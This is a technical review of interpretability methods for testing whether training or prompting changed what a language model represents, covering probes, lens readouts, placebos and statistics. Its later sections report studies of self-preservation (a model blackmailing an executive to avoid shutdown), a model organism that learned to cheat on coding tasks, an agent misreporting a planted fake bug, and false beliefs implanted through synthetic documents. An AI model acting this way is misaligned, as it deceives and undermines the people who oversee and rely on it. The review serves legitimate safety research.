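The data also limit what a researcher can conclude. Joshi and colleagues use the term identifiability for whether the evidence rules out the alternatives. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can separate them. In the champagne example, suppose every prompt about France is in French and every prompt about Japan is in Japanese. A direction learned from these prompts could represent the country or the language. Adding French prompts about Japan makes it possible to tell which. Some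 methods are proven to recover separate concepts when the data vary enough, but researchers still have to check whether their data do.

How well a concept must be separated from others depends on the use. A classifier only needs a representation in which the two classes are separable. Steering may work with a group of directions that hold related concepts, but editing a single fact requires isolating that fact.

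Joshi and colleagues also had language models annotate 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Depending on how they counted conventional phrases, 47% to 54% of the claims used wording that could imply more than the method supported. Their coding treats "encodes" as a claim about mechanism, although many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can decode something. The figure therefore measures how easily readers could be misled, not how many findings are wrong.

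## Designing a test of whether represented content changed

People often want to know whether a new system prompt, a steering vector or a round of fine-tuning changed what a model represents. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a small model on articles about little-known French drinks, such as pommeau. In the J-lens readout for "The capital of the country that makes pommeau is", "France" rarely appears before the training but often appears afterwards. The model may have learned where pommeau comes from, it may have become more inclined to say "France" whatever it reads, or its later layers may have changed so much that the old lens no longer fits.

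### The procedure

1. State the content and the expected change in advance. For example, "France" or "French" will appear more often among the ten highest-ranked words on prompts about these drinks. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, recommends also stating which prompts and which edits the result is an average over, because a different mix can give a different answer.
2. Choose matched inputs. Use the same prompts before and after, plus prompts that should not change, such as ones about Japanese drinks. If "France" rises on those too, the model hasn't learned anything specific about pommeau.
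3. Fix the layers, token positions and scoring rule. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) averaged its J-lens scores over layers 24 to 58, a range based on the original J-lens paper, so its own labels could not influence the choice.
4. Take the readings before and after the edit.
5. Repeat the experiment with a placebo, an edit that resembles the real one but leaves out the content of interest.
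6. Test whether the model uses the content, for example by swapping France for Japan in the activations.

Edits to a prompt or to activations don't change the model's weights, so the same tool still applies. But reading an activation right after editing it can be circular. If someone adds the lens's direction for "France" to an activation and then reads that activation with the same lens, the lens's score for "France" will rise by construction. Reading a later layer at the same token only partly solves this, because the added vector stays in the residual stream. Reading a later token is better, because the content can only get there if the model moves it.

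### Choosing a placebo

A reworded prompt can serve as a placebo for a prompt edit, and a random direction can serve as one for an activation edit. For training, the placebo is a second fine-tuning run on matched data. In the pommeau example, the researcher could use the same articles but replace the passages about origin with equally long ones about how people make the drinks.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, with either correct or subtly harmful answers, and measured how far the activations moved along a direction for power-seeking. Training on correct answers, the placebo, produced a shift about twice as large as the extra shift from harmful answers, although it did not make the model's behaviour less aligned. Comparing the harmful version only with the original model would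 have attributed the whole shift to the harmful advice, when most of it came from fine-tuning in general.

A test may need more than one placebo. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) added about 2,000 judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a news text to 20,000 ordinary training conversations. One control had only the conversations, a second had the judgments with random labels, and a third had the same texts with an unrelated question. The random-label control shows the effect of practising the question without valid information about the answer. By one measure, random labels changed the activations at the answer position about 40% as much as correct labels did, but they barely changed the answers.

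### Separating a change in content from a change in fit

The cross-application design tests whether a probe fails after a model is trained further because the content the model represents has changed or because the probe no longer fits the way the model represents it. The researcher applies the old probe to the model from before and after this training, then trains a new probe on the later model. The AUROC scores in this table are invented.

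| Probe and model | Content in a new direction | Content no longer linearly decodable |
|---|---|---|
| Old probe, old model | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Old probe, new model | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Refitted probe, new model | 0.89 | 0.55 |

The old probe's score falls to 0.62 in both columns, so it can't show which case applies. If the refitted probe scores 0.89, the content is still there but in a different direction. If it scores 0.55, a linear probe can no longer recover the content at that layer and position, though the content may still be elsewhere or in a nonlinear form. Both probes need to be trained on the same amount of data and tested on the same held-out texts.

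The comparison should use AUROC, because accuracy also depends on the probe's threshold. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a frozen probe that stopped flagging harmful responses during fine-tuning. Its average scores fell for both harmful and harmless responses, which put the harmful ones below the fixed threshold, but a fresh probe could still separate the two. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), frozen probes seemed to get worse at later steps of a puzzle, but their AUROC stayed at 1.0. In such cases, a new threshold may be enough to correct the probe.

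A change of direction can be quite large before it does much harm. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The direction from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but on the main test the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Simple geometry explains part of this. If the two classes form round clouds of equal spread and only the rotation $\theta$ matters, then

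$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{old probe}} = \Phi\big(\cos\theta \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{refitted}})\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rotation of 30 degrees would lower 0.89 only to 0.86. A fall to 0.62 would take about 76 degrees.

The angle alone can understate how well the old probe still separates the classes, so the test also needs to run the probe. On the models trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, Tsatsos's probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the angle predicted. Directions for 38 labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", also rotated by comparable amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to harmfulness.

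A refitted probe needs its own text-only baseline. Both models are tested on the same prompts, so if the answer can be predicted from those words alone, the new probe will score well whatever the training did. Running the new probe on the old model, as Laubrock did, also helps. If it scores 0.88 there, the "new" direction already carried the content before training, and the training may only have removed another copy.

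### When to refit a lens or a dictionary

A lens fitted to the old model reads both sets of activations in the same way. But Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the J-lens matrix depends on every later layer, so it is specific to one model. If those layers change, a refitted lens can give a different readout for the same activation. A researcher who uses only the refitted lens can't tell whether the activation changed or the model now turns it into words differently.

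Applying each lens to both models' activations helps show whether the activations or the later layers changed. If "France" appears when the old model's lens is applied to the new model's activations, the activations probably changed. If it appears when the new model's lens is applied to the old model's activations, the later layers probably changed. Both can change at once. The lenses should be fitted the same way on the same passages, as in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, so that differences in fitting don't affect the comparison.

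The final normalization and unembedding can also change during training. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applied a lens fitted to the base version of Olmo 3 7B to three later checkpoints. It also checked how much the reported word ranks depended on the choice of final decoding step. Anyone who keeps a lens fixed should run the same check.

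With an SAE, the test should keep the old dictionary by default, because retraining gives many different features even when the model hasn't changed. This works only if the old dictionary reconstructs the new activations well. Tsatsos recounts that a dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral-7B recovered 98.85% of the chat version's loss, almost as much as the chat version's own dictionary (99.01%). For the first Gemma 2B model, the base dictionary reconstructed the chat activations poorly. In such a case, a crosscoder is a better choice. It learns a single dictionary from both models at once and shows which features they share.

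### Subtracting the placebo

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the target words appear in 4% of readouts before the pommeau training and 31% after it. Under the placebo training, they go from 4% to 12%. The difference-in-differences estimate is

$$(31-4)-(12-4)=27-8=19 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Training on articles about drinks without the passages about origin raises the rate from 4% to 12%, or 8 points. Including those passages raises it another 19 points, to 31%. Both versions start from the same model and prompts, so the effect of the passages is 31 minus 12, and the 4% isn't needed to calculate it. The earlier readings are essential when the starting points differ, for example when the comparison is with prompts about other drinks. The method assumes that the general effect of training is equally large in both versions, which is doubtful when a rate is close to 0% or 100%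 and has little room to move.

The estimate also needs an interval. Say there are 100 prompts about 100 different drinks, with 50 readouts from each. For prompt $i$, let $b_i$ and $a_i$ be the shares of its readouts that contain a target word before and after training. Then

$$d_i = (a_i - b_i)_{\text{real}} - (a_i - b_i)_{\text{placebo}}, \qquad 95\%\text{ interval} = \bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

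where $\bar d$ is the average of the $d_i$, $s$ is their standard deviation and $n$ is the number of prompts. If $s$ is 40 points, the standard error is 4 and the interval runs from 11 to 27 points.

Treating all 5,000 readouts as separate samples would give an interval of 17 to 21 points, which is five times too narrow. Readouts from one prompt are not independent, because attention and the residual stream carry the same content across tokens and layers. If "France" appears in one readout, it will probably appear in neighbouring ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found the same problem in a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

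Rewordings don't add independent samples either. If the 100 prompts covered 20 drinks in five wordings each, the sample size would be 20. For measures that aren't simple averages, such as AUROC, a researcher can bootstrap by drawing whole drinks at random with replacement, keeping all the readouts for each one, recomputing the measure, and repeating this thousands of times. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) resamples whole examples because its interventions on the same example are correlated. If each prompt gives only a yes or a no, a researcher can use McNemar's test, as Basu and colleagues did, to compare the number of prompts that changed from yes to no with the number that changed from no to yes.

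An uncertainty interval computed over test prompts applies only to the particular models tested. When Kaplan repeated a fine-tune with a different random seed, some internal readings differed by about 20% of the full effect of the harmful training. Drawing a different sample of test prompts changed them by only 1% to 3%. To claim that a kind of training data changes what models represent, a researcher needs several training runs of both the real and the placebo version.

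### Four outcomes that look the same from outside

Suppose that after some other training, a model stops answering "Paris" to the champagne question. The training may have removed the country from the activations or moved it to another direction. Or the country may still be there but no longer influence the answer. The model may also still work out "Paris" and have only learned to respond differently, for example by declining geography questions. It could write the same text in all four cases.

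| What happened | Old probe on new model | Refitted probe | Swapping France for Japan in the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content removed | Fails | Fails | There is no direction left to swap |
| Content moved | Fails | Works | Shifts the preference from "Paris" to "Tokyo", but only along the new direction |
| Content intact but no longer read | Works | Works | Doesn't shift the preference |
| Only the output changed | Works | Works | Shifts the preference, even if the model says neither word |

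The preference here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Tokyo". A model that now declines to answer can still have this preference, so we couldn't distinguish the last two rows by looking only at what it writes.

Laubrock uses signal detection theory to make a similar distinction. If a model has only become more likely to give one answer, its preference for that answer shifts by the same amount on every prompt, so the ranking of the prompts stays the same. Two base models in the study labeled almost every negated statement false, which could have been this kind of shift. But one of them also tended to have a stronger preference for "true" on false statements than on true ones, which a uniform shift can't cause. A probe could still separate the true and false statements perfectly.

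Each row in the table has a way of going wrong:

- To claim removal, the refitted probe has to fail at other layers and positions too. A probe for some unrelated property should still work on the new model, to rule out a fault in how the software collects activations.
- To claim that the content moved, the researcher has to show that the model uses the new direction, since a refitted probe may have found a copy that plays no part in the answer.
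- To claim that the model no longer reads the content, the same swap must have worked on the old model. Backup components can also hide the effect of a swap, so it helps to swap at several layers and positions at once.
- To claim that only the output changed, it helps to ask in another format, such as multiple choice.

If the old and new models have the same architecture and similar activations, patching between them can show where the change lies. The researcher copies the old model's activations into the new model as it runs, either at the word "champagne" or at the tokens after it. If only patching the later tokens brings back "Paris", the change probably lies in how the model takes up the information.

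Patching at only one layer can mislead, because the result can depend on the layer. In one of Laubrock's models, patching the tokens of a statement transferred 82% of the effect of training at layer 12, 33% at layer 16 and none from layer 20 onward. Combining parts of two models can also give results outside the range of both, so it is worth running the same patches on a task that the training did not affect. That task should be about as hard for the model as the original one, because small disturbances matter more when the model is close to guessing.

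### Words and features chosen after the results

If you compare two sets of readouts without first predicting what will change, you will find words that rose. Even if nothing had changed, testing each of 65,536 SAE features at the usual 5% level would flag about 3,300 of them. Picking the feature with the largest change and reporting its ordinary confidence interval exaggerates the effect, because chance is part of why it ranked first.

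The simplest remedy is to use half the prompts to find the words or features and the other half to measure them. All prompts about the same drink should go in the same half. It also helps to run the same search on the placebo model. If the largest rise there is 15 points, a 16-point rise in the real model is unremarkable.

When splitting would leave too few prompts, the researcher can correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by that number, which limits the chance of even one false alarm. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and misses fewer real changes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported changes, so it suits a search whose results someone will check later.

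The number of tests includes every layer, position and word list the researcher tried. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tested 22 lens readouts at 11 positions, or 242 combinations. If none were related to the behaviour, about 12 would still pass at the 5% level by chance. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, applies its corrections to every comparison it runs, including any the user might prefer to leave out.

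Checking the results during the experiment and stopping when they look good causes the same problem. Asiaee proposes confidence sequences, intervals that stay valid however often someone checks the results. For an average of 1,000 independent scores between 0 and 1, the simplest version has a margin of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 when the sample size is fixed in advance. A more elaborate version adapts to how much the scores vary, and it needed 10 to 30 times fewer samples in Asiaee's experiments.

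### Supporting a claim of no change

To support a claim of no change, the researcher first decides how large a change would matter, say 5 percentage points. If the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between −5 and +5, the researcher can rule out a change that large at the usual 5% level. An estimate of 1 point with a standard error of 2 meets this condition, because its interval runs from −2.3 to 4.3. With a standard error of 4, the interval runs from −5.6 to 7.6, and the researcher can only say that the experiment found no change.

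The transferred probes lost almost nothing on average, but the intervals included losses of up to 0.045 AUROC in one model family. The true limits are somewhat wider because the test rounds shared training prompts. Tsatsos therefore reports similar accuracy and does not claim equivalence.

The measurement must also be able to detect a loss. Laubrock moved probes between old and new checkpoints and found little loss at the tokens of the text being judged. But on one set of texts, the probes reached the maximum measurable score in 89% of the tests, so a moderate loss would not have shown up. Using harder test texts would solve this problem.

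Deliberately introducing a known change tests whether the tool is sensitive enough to detect it. Kaplan varied the share of harmful answers in the training data. The power-seeking reading had no detectable shift at 7.5% harmful answers, and at 25% it moved by a fifth of its full shift. But readings from two training runs that differed only in their seed were 16% of the full shift apart, so even the shift at 25% was barely above the noise. An unchanged reading from this tool could not have ruled out a small share of harmful answers in the training data.

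## What before-and-after studies have found

Researchers have compared readings before and after they reworded a prompt, put a model through full post-training, or trained it on a narrow dataset. The readings usually changed, but the cause is often less clear because several of these studies have no placebo.

### Telling a model what to think about

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence while thinking about something else, and read the J-lens at the copied words. When they told it to concentrate on citrus fruits, "orange" topped the lens's list at a range of layers in the middle of the word "crookedly". When they told it to work out 3² − 2, the list went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" from earlier to later layers. The model wrote the same sentence each time, so the copied text can't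 explain the difference.

They then compared several kinds of instruction, each in five to eight phrasings. As in the tests of the lens, a concept almost never topped the list unless the prompt named it, and naming it put it there nearly as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. The concept topped the list about as often when the prompt said "Do not think about it" as when the prompt only named it. Calling the concept irrelevant to the task made this much less frequent, though it still happened.

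Whether the models can ignore a concept on request therefore depends on the comparison. Oranges are more likely to appear after an instruction to ignore them than after a prompt that never mentions them, but less likely than after a prompt that only mentions them. The second comparison is the right one for measuring the instruction's effect, since nobody can tell a model to ignore oranges without mentioning them. By that standard, the models could make a concept less likely to appear, but there is little evidence that they could make it more likely.

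These results hold for concepts and sums, but results on a third task, silently counting the characters in a line, depended much more on the wording. On Claude Opus 4.5, the share of top-ranked numbers that matched the true count ranged from 14% to 56% across phrasings of the same request. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda reports "moderate success" in replicating the instruction experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, but has no good explanation of how a model does this.

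Another experiment changes only the question in front of a passage, which avoids naming the concept. One question asks for the next word, and the other asks for a property of the text, such as the next word's part of speech. For a passage that called for an adjective, the model answered the first question with "unacceptable", and "adjective" appeared nowhere in the readout. With the second question, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. Results were similar for tense, dialect, register, grammatical number and tone.

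The model took account of the property under both questions. For example, it continued a passage in British spelling with "colour" even when it wasn't asked about dialect. The question changed whether the property's name appeared in the lens. Asking about parts of speech may bring up the names of all of them, so it would help to know how often "noun" and "verb" also appeared.

In a third experiment, the researchers asked the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, which raised "python" in the J-lens readout. They also took a probe for real Python code and removed the part that J-lens directions could reconstruct. They ran the same test on tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 texts for each property. The instruction typically raised the lens reading by several standard deviations but left the probe reading within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Texts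 that really had the property moved the probe reading by three to six standard deviations.

The probe makes it unlikely that the model now treated the code as Python, as the lens alone might have suggested. The comparison was with a neutral instruction, not one that merely mentioned Python, so the word alone could have caused the rise in the lens reading.

### Making a test look real

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how strongly the model represents that it is being tested, which prompts rarely mention. Their score is the average J-lens log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for a hundred unrelated words such as "guitar". For eleven evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, they compared the original prompts with versions rewritten to keep the task but read more like real use. The rewritten prompts scored lower on all eleven, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded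 zero on eight. In another test, on six evaluations, steering the model towards awareness of testing raised the score and steering it away lowered the score.

The score is a rough measure, since only ten of sixteen evaluations scored higher than ordinary Claude.ai conversations. It could also reflect the artificial style of the prompts, as Šekrst and Geld argued about the NLA version of this experiment.

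To find out whether the model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour, the researchers used a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 can blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. They removed the J-lens directions for 28 words and fragments such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The share of responses in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

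Nanda suggests that blackmail may have risen simply because removing the direction for "simulation" stopped the model from writing the word. A response that never states the suspicion will continue differently from one that does. Nanda still expects some real effect. A useful control would ban the same words from the output without editing the activations. If blackmail rose as much, the experiment would provide little evidence about silent suspicion.

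### Reactions that appear earlier after post-training

Gurnee and colleagues wrote two versions of the overdose prompt that differ only in the dose of Tylenol, 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. They read the lens at the word "is" in the user's report that the pain is gone. In the assistant-trained model, the lens's list contained "safe" and "maximum" for the normal dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. In the base model, it contained "pain", "now" and "feels" for both. The normal dose is a good control because it shows that the assistant-trained model doesn't produce warnings whenever someone mentions medication.

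They repeated the comparison on three small sets of prompts, with words chosen beforehand for each:

- In nine prompts, the user mentioned a recent death while asking about something practical. The words were "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy".
- In ten, the user described doing something hazardous, such as sanding old paint without a respirator. The words included "danger" and "toxic".
- In seven, the user asked the model to think of an item and not reveal it yet. The word was whatever the model later answered.

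These words tended to be at or near the top of the list while the assistant-trained model was still processing the user's message, but in the base model they usually got there only after the reply had begun.

The lens could work less well on the base model. The replies are some evidence against this, since both models' lists showed the expected words there. But the lens might work on a base model's replies and not when the model is processing a user's message. A probe for danger, trained separately on each model at the word "is", would help settle this. If the probe worked on the base model too, that would mean the base model assesses the dose early but not in a form the lens can detect.

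One reason to expect the base model to differ is that it has learned to predict the user's next word, and "pain" and "feels" are useful for that. Post-training largely removes the need for this prediction, so the model can use those positions to prepare its reply.

The post-trained model also reacted when made to act against its preferences. The researchers first asked it to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then started its reply with the option it had rejected. Right after that option, "BUT" in capitals appeared strongly in the lens, much more than in the base model or when the reply started with the preferred option. The text gave no sign of this, and in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given. When the models were forced to make factual errors, other words of conflict, such as "false" and "despite", appeared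 in the lens for both, while "BUT" appeared much less.

In one test, the models were told not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. Across 40 concepts, words beginning with "fail" reached the top five on 93% of trials in the post-trained model and 17% in the base model. For "damn", the figures were 82% and 30%. Neither ever appeared when the models were told to think about the concept.

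Gurnee and colleagues call it speculative to interpret the words as the model noticing that it has failed, because they could be a response to the instruction itself. The best test would compare failed trials with successful ones, but with these prompts the forbidden concept reached the top five in nearly every trial, so there were almost no successes to compare.

### Answers that don't follow what a probe can read

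These comparisons can't show whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it uses what it represents. Laubrock designed a study around that question. Six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Laubrock scored both the models' preferences and linear probes with

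$$d' = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 0 is chance, and a score of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76. A negative score means that the model ranks the texts the wrong way round.

The probes did well, with median scores of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries. The models' own answers were mostly near chance, and many were below it. Post-training lowered their scores in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average. Gemma 3 12B's score on the textbook summaries fell the most, from 1.64 to 0.68.

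The mean decline across three wordings of the question was 0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three. Putting 16 correctly labelled examples in the prompt improved most of the models tested, both base and post-trained, but didn't close the gap between the base and post-trained models.

To locate the change, Laubrock swapped activations between base models and versions that had undergone supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training. On the textbook summaries, the base version of Apertus, an open 8-billion-parameter model, scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned version scored −0.04. Swapping the activations for the text itself at layer 16 made almost no difference. When the fine-tuned model instead received the base model's activations for the tokens after the text, which contain the question, its score rose to 0.41. The reverse swap lowered the base model's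 score to −0.42, below either model's original score.

At layer 16, then, the difference was in how the model used the text when processing the question. In Apertus, the representation of the text also differed at earlier layers. Exchanging the text's activations in layers 2 to 12 transferred between a fifth and two-thirds of the difference in most cases. In OLMo 2, doing so transferred none of the difference at any layer.

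The main weakness of the authorship experiment is that its probes picked up vocabulary and style. A classifier that only counted words scored 1.73 on the chats, higher than the typical probe, and a probe on the input vectors scored 1.48. A probe trained on newspaper text ranked the chats the wrong way round in the models tested. So the models had no general representation of AI authorship that their answers failed to reflect, and "knows but doesn't say" would be too strong a description. A classifier can use the vocabulary and style preserved in the activations to identify the author, but only within one type of text at a time.

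### Training the answer to use the information

Laubrock's second case, which used public data, had the opposite result. The models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes trained on these statements were perfect on every base model, but the models' own answers scored −0.88 for base Apertus and 0.80 for base OLMo 2. After supervised fine-tuning, Apertus scored 4.54, the maximum, and OLMo 2 scored 3.36.

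Fine-tuning mostly taught Apertus to use something it already represented. In OLMo 2, patching showed that fine-tuning had also changed the activations of the statement itself, even when the statement came before the question and its activations could not depend on what was asked. The perfect probes could not show this because they were perfect both before and after fine-tuning. A probe trained on affirmative statements did reveal a change, scoring −1.28 on negated statements in the base version of OLMo 2 and 0.69 in the fine-tuned version.

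The mix of tasks in the fine-tuning data may explain why the same training harmed one judgment and repaired another. OLMo 2's data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true, but a keyword search found none to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Laubrock tested this explanation in a fine-tuning experiment that added 2,000 authorship judgments, all of news articles, to a small sample of the official data. The table shows $d'$ for the models' answers.

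| Texts judged | Correct labels | Random labels | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other news articles | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels improved the answers on everything except the chats, where they fell below chance. The probes at the text positions barely changed. The reversal on the chats makes sense if the model had learned to use the features that identify AI-written news. To check this, Laubrock applied a news probe from the original base model to the chats. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and at 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Word and character counts from the same news articles predicted the answers less well (0.32 and 0.43), so the fine-tuned models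 seem to have relied on more than surface vocabulary.

This is the strongest before-and-after result of the group because the study included placebos, three training runs per condition and a prediction about individual texts. It still doesn't explain the decline after ordinary post-training. Training on the same sample of fine-tuning data without the added judgments did not reproduce that decline, but the sample was only 2% of the official data.

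### Counterfactual reflection training

If a model's silent reasoning uses representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say if asked should change how it behaves when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5 with what they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. They took ten thousand tasks from Anthropic's training environments, let the model work on each and cut it off at a random turn.
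2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. The original model wrote an answer of two to four paragraphs. It had twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude in its prompt, and had to apply them to the situation in its own words.
4. They deleted the principles from the prompt and trained the model to produce the answer without them. Only the answer counted towards the training loss.

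The tests never asked the model to reflect. In the first, the model continued one of 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted a fake one. A user then asked for a short progress summary. A grader scored each summary from 0, for openly admitting the fake, to 1, for presenting it as real. The second test used 100 short role-plays, each with a hidden instruction to deceive, such as overstating a client's legal risk to bring in more fees. The model scored 0 for refusing and telling the user, and 1 for promoting the hidden agenda.

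Training lowered both scores considerably. Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" also appeared more often in the J-lens readouts for the test prompts, before the model had written anything. To find out whether these representations caused the improvement, the researchers picked the ethics-related words that had risen most, 176 for the first test and 63 for the second, and ablated their J-lens directions.

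| Test and condition | Original model | After reflection training |
|---|---|---|
| Fake bug, no ablation | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Fake bug, words ablated | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Role-play, no ablation | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Role-play, words ablated | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the fake-bug test, ablation removed nearly the whole benefit. The trained model went back to 0.22, and the original model stayed at 0.25. On the role-plays, where a higher score is worse, ablation raised the trained model's score by 0.18 and the original model's by 0.10. With the words ablated in both models, the trained one is still ahead by 0.25, compared with 0.33 before ablation, so about three-quarters of the benefit remains.

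The only control for the ablation is the same edit on the original model. This is a weak control because the researchers chose the words that training made more active, so removing them probably disturbs the original model less. They report no ablation of an equally large random set of word directions in the trained model, although they used size-matched controls in other experiments in the paper. Removing 176 other active directions might also have brought the score back up.

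Nanda's point about the blackmail experiment applies here too. An honest summary has to contain words like "honestly" or "I should be transparent". Ablating the directions for those words could make it harder for the model to write an admission, even if its reasoning didn't change.

The training also had no control. A model trained on equally long reflections about a topic such as writing efficient code would show how much of the gain comes from reflecting on ethics. On the fake-bug test, the behaviour may have carried over because the test resembles the training data. In training, the model saw an unfinished task, sometimes with misconduct in it, followed by a user's question, and learned to reply with a frank account. The test also consists of a transcript with misconduct in it and a user's question. The role-plays look less like the training data, so they are better evidence that the effect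 generalizes, but the ablation explained least there.

Nanda calls the training technique "very cool" but doesn't consider it much evidence for the paper's main claims, because many theories of how language models work could have suggested it. That seems right, since many people would expect a model trained to talk about honesty to become more honest, whether or not they believed in a workspace. Only the ablation tests the workspace theory specifically, and it needs the missing control.

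### Four checkpoints of a model that learned to cheat

The model organism that cheats on coding tasks is useful for before-and-after comparisons because it has checkpoints from three stages of training, plus a baseline. The first checkpoint was trained on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat. The second also went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat and became more broadly misaligned. The third then went through safety training, which fixed its behaviour in chats but not in longer coding tasks. The baseline was trained without the documents about cheating or any reinforcement learning.

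Gurnee and colleagues used the same 40 coding requests to compare how often words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the J-lens readout at the start of each checkpoint's reply. The count was already substantial after training on the documents, rose further with reinforcement learning and fell partway back after safety training. It matched the behaviour in the last two stages but not the first, because the first checkpoint had not yet been rewarded for cheating. The signal was weaker when the researchers averaged over the first 20 tokens of the model's reply, and it was absent on non-coding requests.

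No checkpoint was trained on documents about another topic or with reinforcement learning on tasks that can't be cheated. The rise after reinforcement learning might therefore come partly from coding practice, which could strengthen whatever the model had learned from the documents to associate with code. Nanda has a separate reason for not being particularly impressed by the result, suspecting that this kind of misalignment has a strong linear direction that other methods can easily detect.

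### Facts taught through documents

The first of those checkpoints shows that training a model on text about something can change a lens readout. Researchers also use synthetic documents to make a model believe something false, then ask whether it represents the new claim as it represents facts it learned normally.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) tested which properties of the documents affect how strongly a model believes the false fact. The researchers had Claude revise the documents with one property in mind at a time and compared the results. Making the documents more consistent with one another and with the invented background strengthened the belief a lot, and so did stating the false fact more directly. Making them more realistic mattered much less. The apparent authority of the people and institutions making the claim also mattered less, which is surprising because earlier work had suggested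 that models learn to trust reliable-looking sources. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat, mostly on a test that presented the model with highly technical descriptions.

Training documents that state an implanted claim consistently and directly also repeat the same words together many times, so a probe that tracks only whether words belong together could score the claim as true. Some probes trained on affirmative statements seem to work this way. Testing the negated claim is a simple way to check for this. After a model has been successfully trained on the claim that a city is in Peru, a probe that tracks truth should rate "The city is in Peru" as true and "The city is not in Peru" as false, while a probe that tracks association would rate both as true.

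Training meant to remove a fact can stop a model from stating it, even though a probe can still read it. A probe could still read information that Jayabahu's lying model had stopped stating, but the prompts stated that information, so this example doesn't show what happens to a fact stored in the weights.

### One dictionary for two models

The studies so far tested for particular words or judgments. A crosscoder instead searches for differences that nobody has named. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, usually a base model and its fine-tuned version. Each feature has one value $z_i$ for a given token but two directions, $a_i$ for the base model and $b_i$ for the fine-tuned one. Both models' activations are rebuilt from the same values:

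$$\hat h_{\text{base}} = \sum_i z_i a_i, \qquad \hat h_{\text{tuned}} = \sum_i z_i b_i,$$

leaving out constants. If $a_i$ has almost no length, the feature contributes only to the fine-tuned model, so it looks like something the training added.

Laubrock cites crosscoder work by Minder and colleagues suggesting that much of what chat training adds is concentrated at the tokens of the chat template, the markers between the user's message and the reply. Laubrock's own patching results fit this and extend it to prompts without a template, where the change was still mostly at the tokens after the text. The position where the prompt poses the task may be what matters, regardless of which tokens are there.

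Features that look new can be an artefact of how the crosscoder was trained. The standard loss adds a penalty to the reconstruction errors:

$$\lambda \sum_i z_i\big(\lVert a_i\rVert + \lVert b_i\rVert\big).$$

Suppose a feature with the value 1 contributes a vector of length 1 to the fine-tuned model and 0.04 to the base model. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the total of error and penalty is lowest when each direction's length is its true length minus $\lambda/2$, or zero if that would be negative. The fine-tuned model's direction gets a length of 0.95. The base model's gets zero, because a length of 0.04 would add more to the penalty than it would take off the error. A shared feature that is weak in the base model then looks new in the fine-tuned model.

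Strong features can be affected too. Suppose a concept is equally present in both models. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared feature or with two separate ones, each of which has a direction in only one model. The penalty is the same either way because it adds up the lengths of the directions. With two separate features, the concept would appear both as something the training removed and as something it added.

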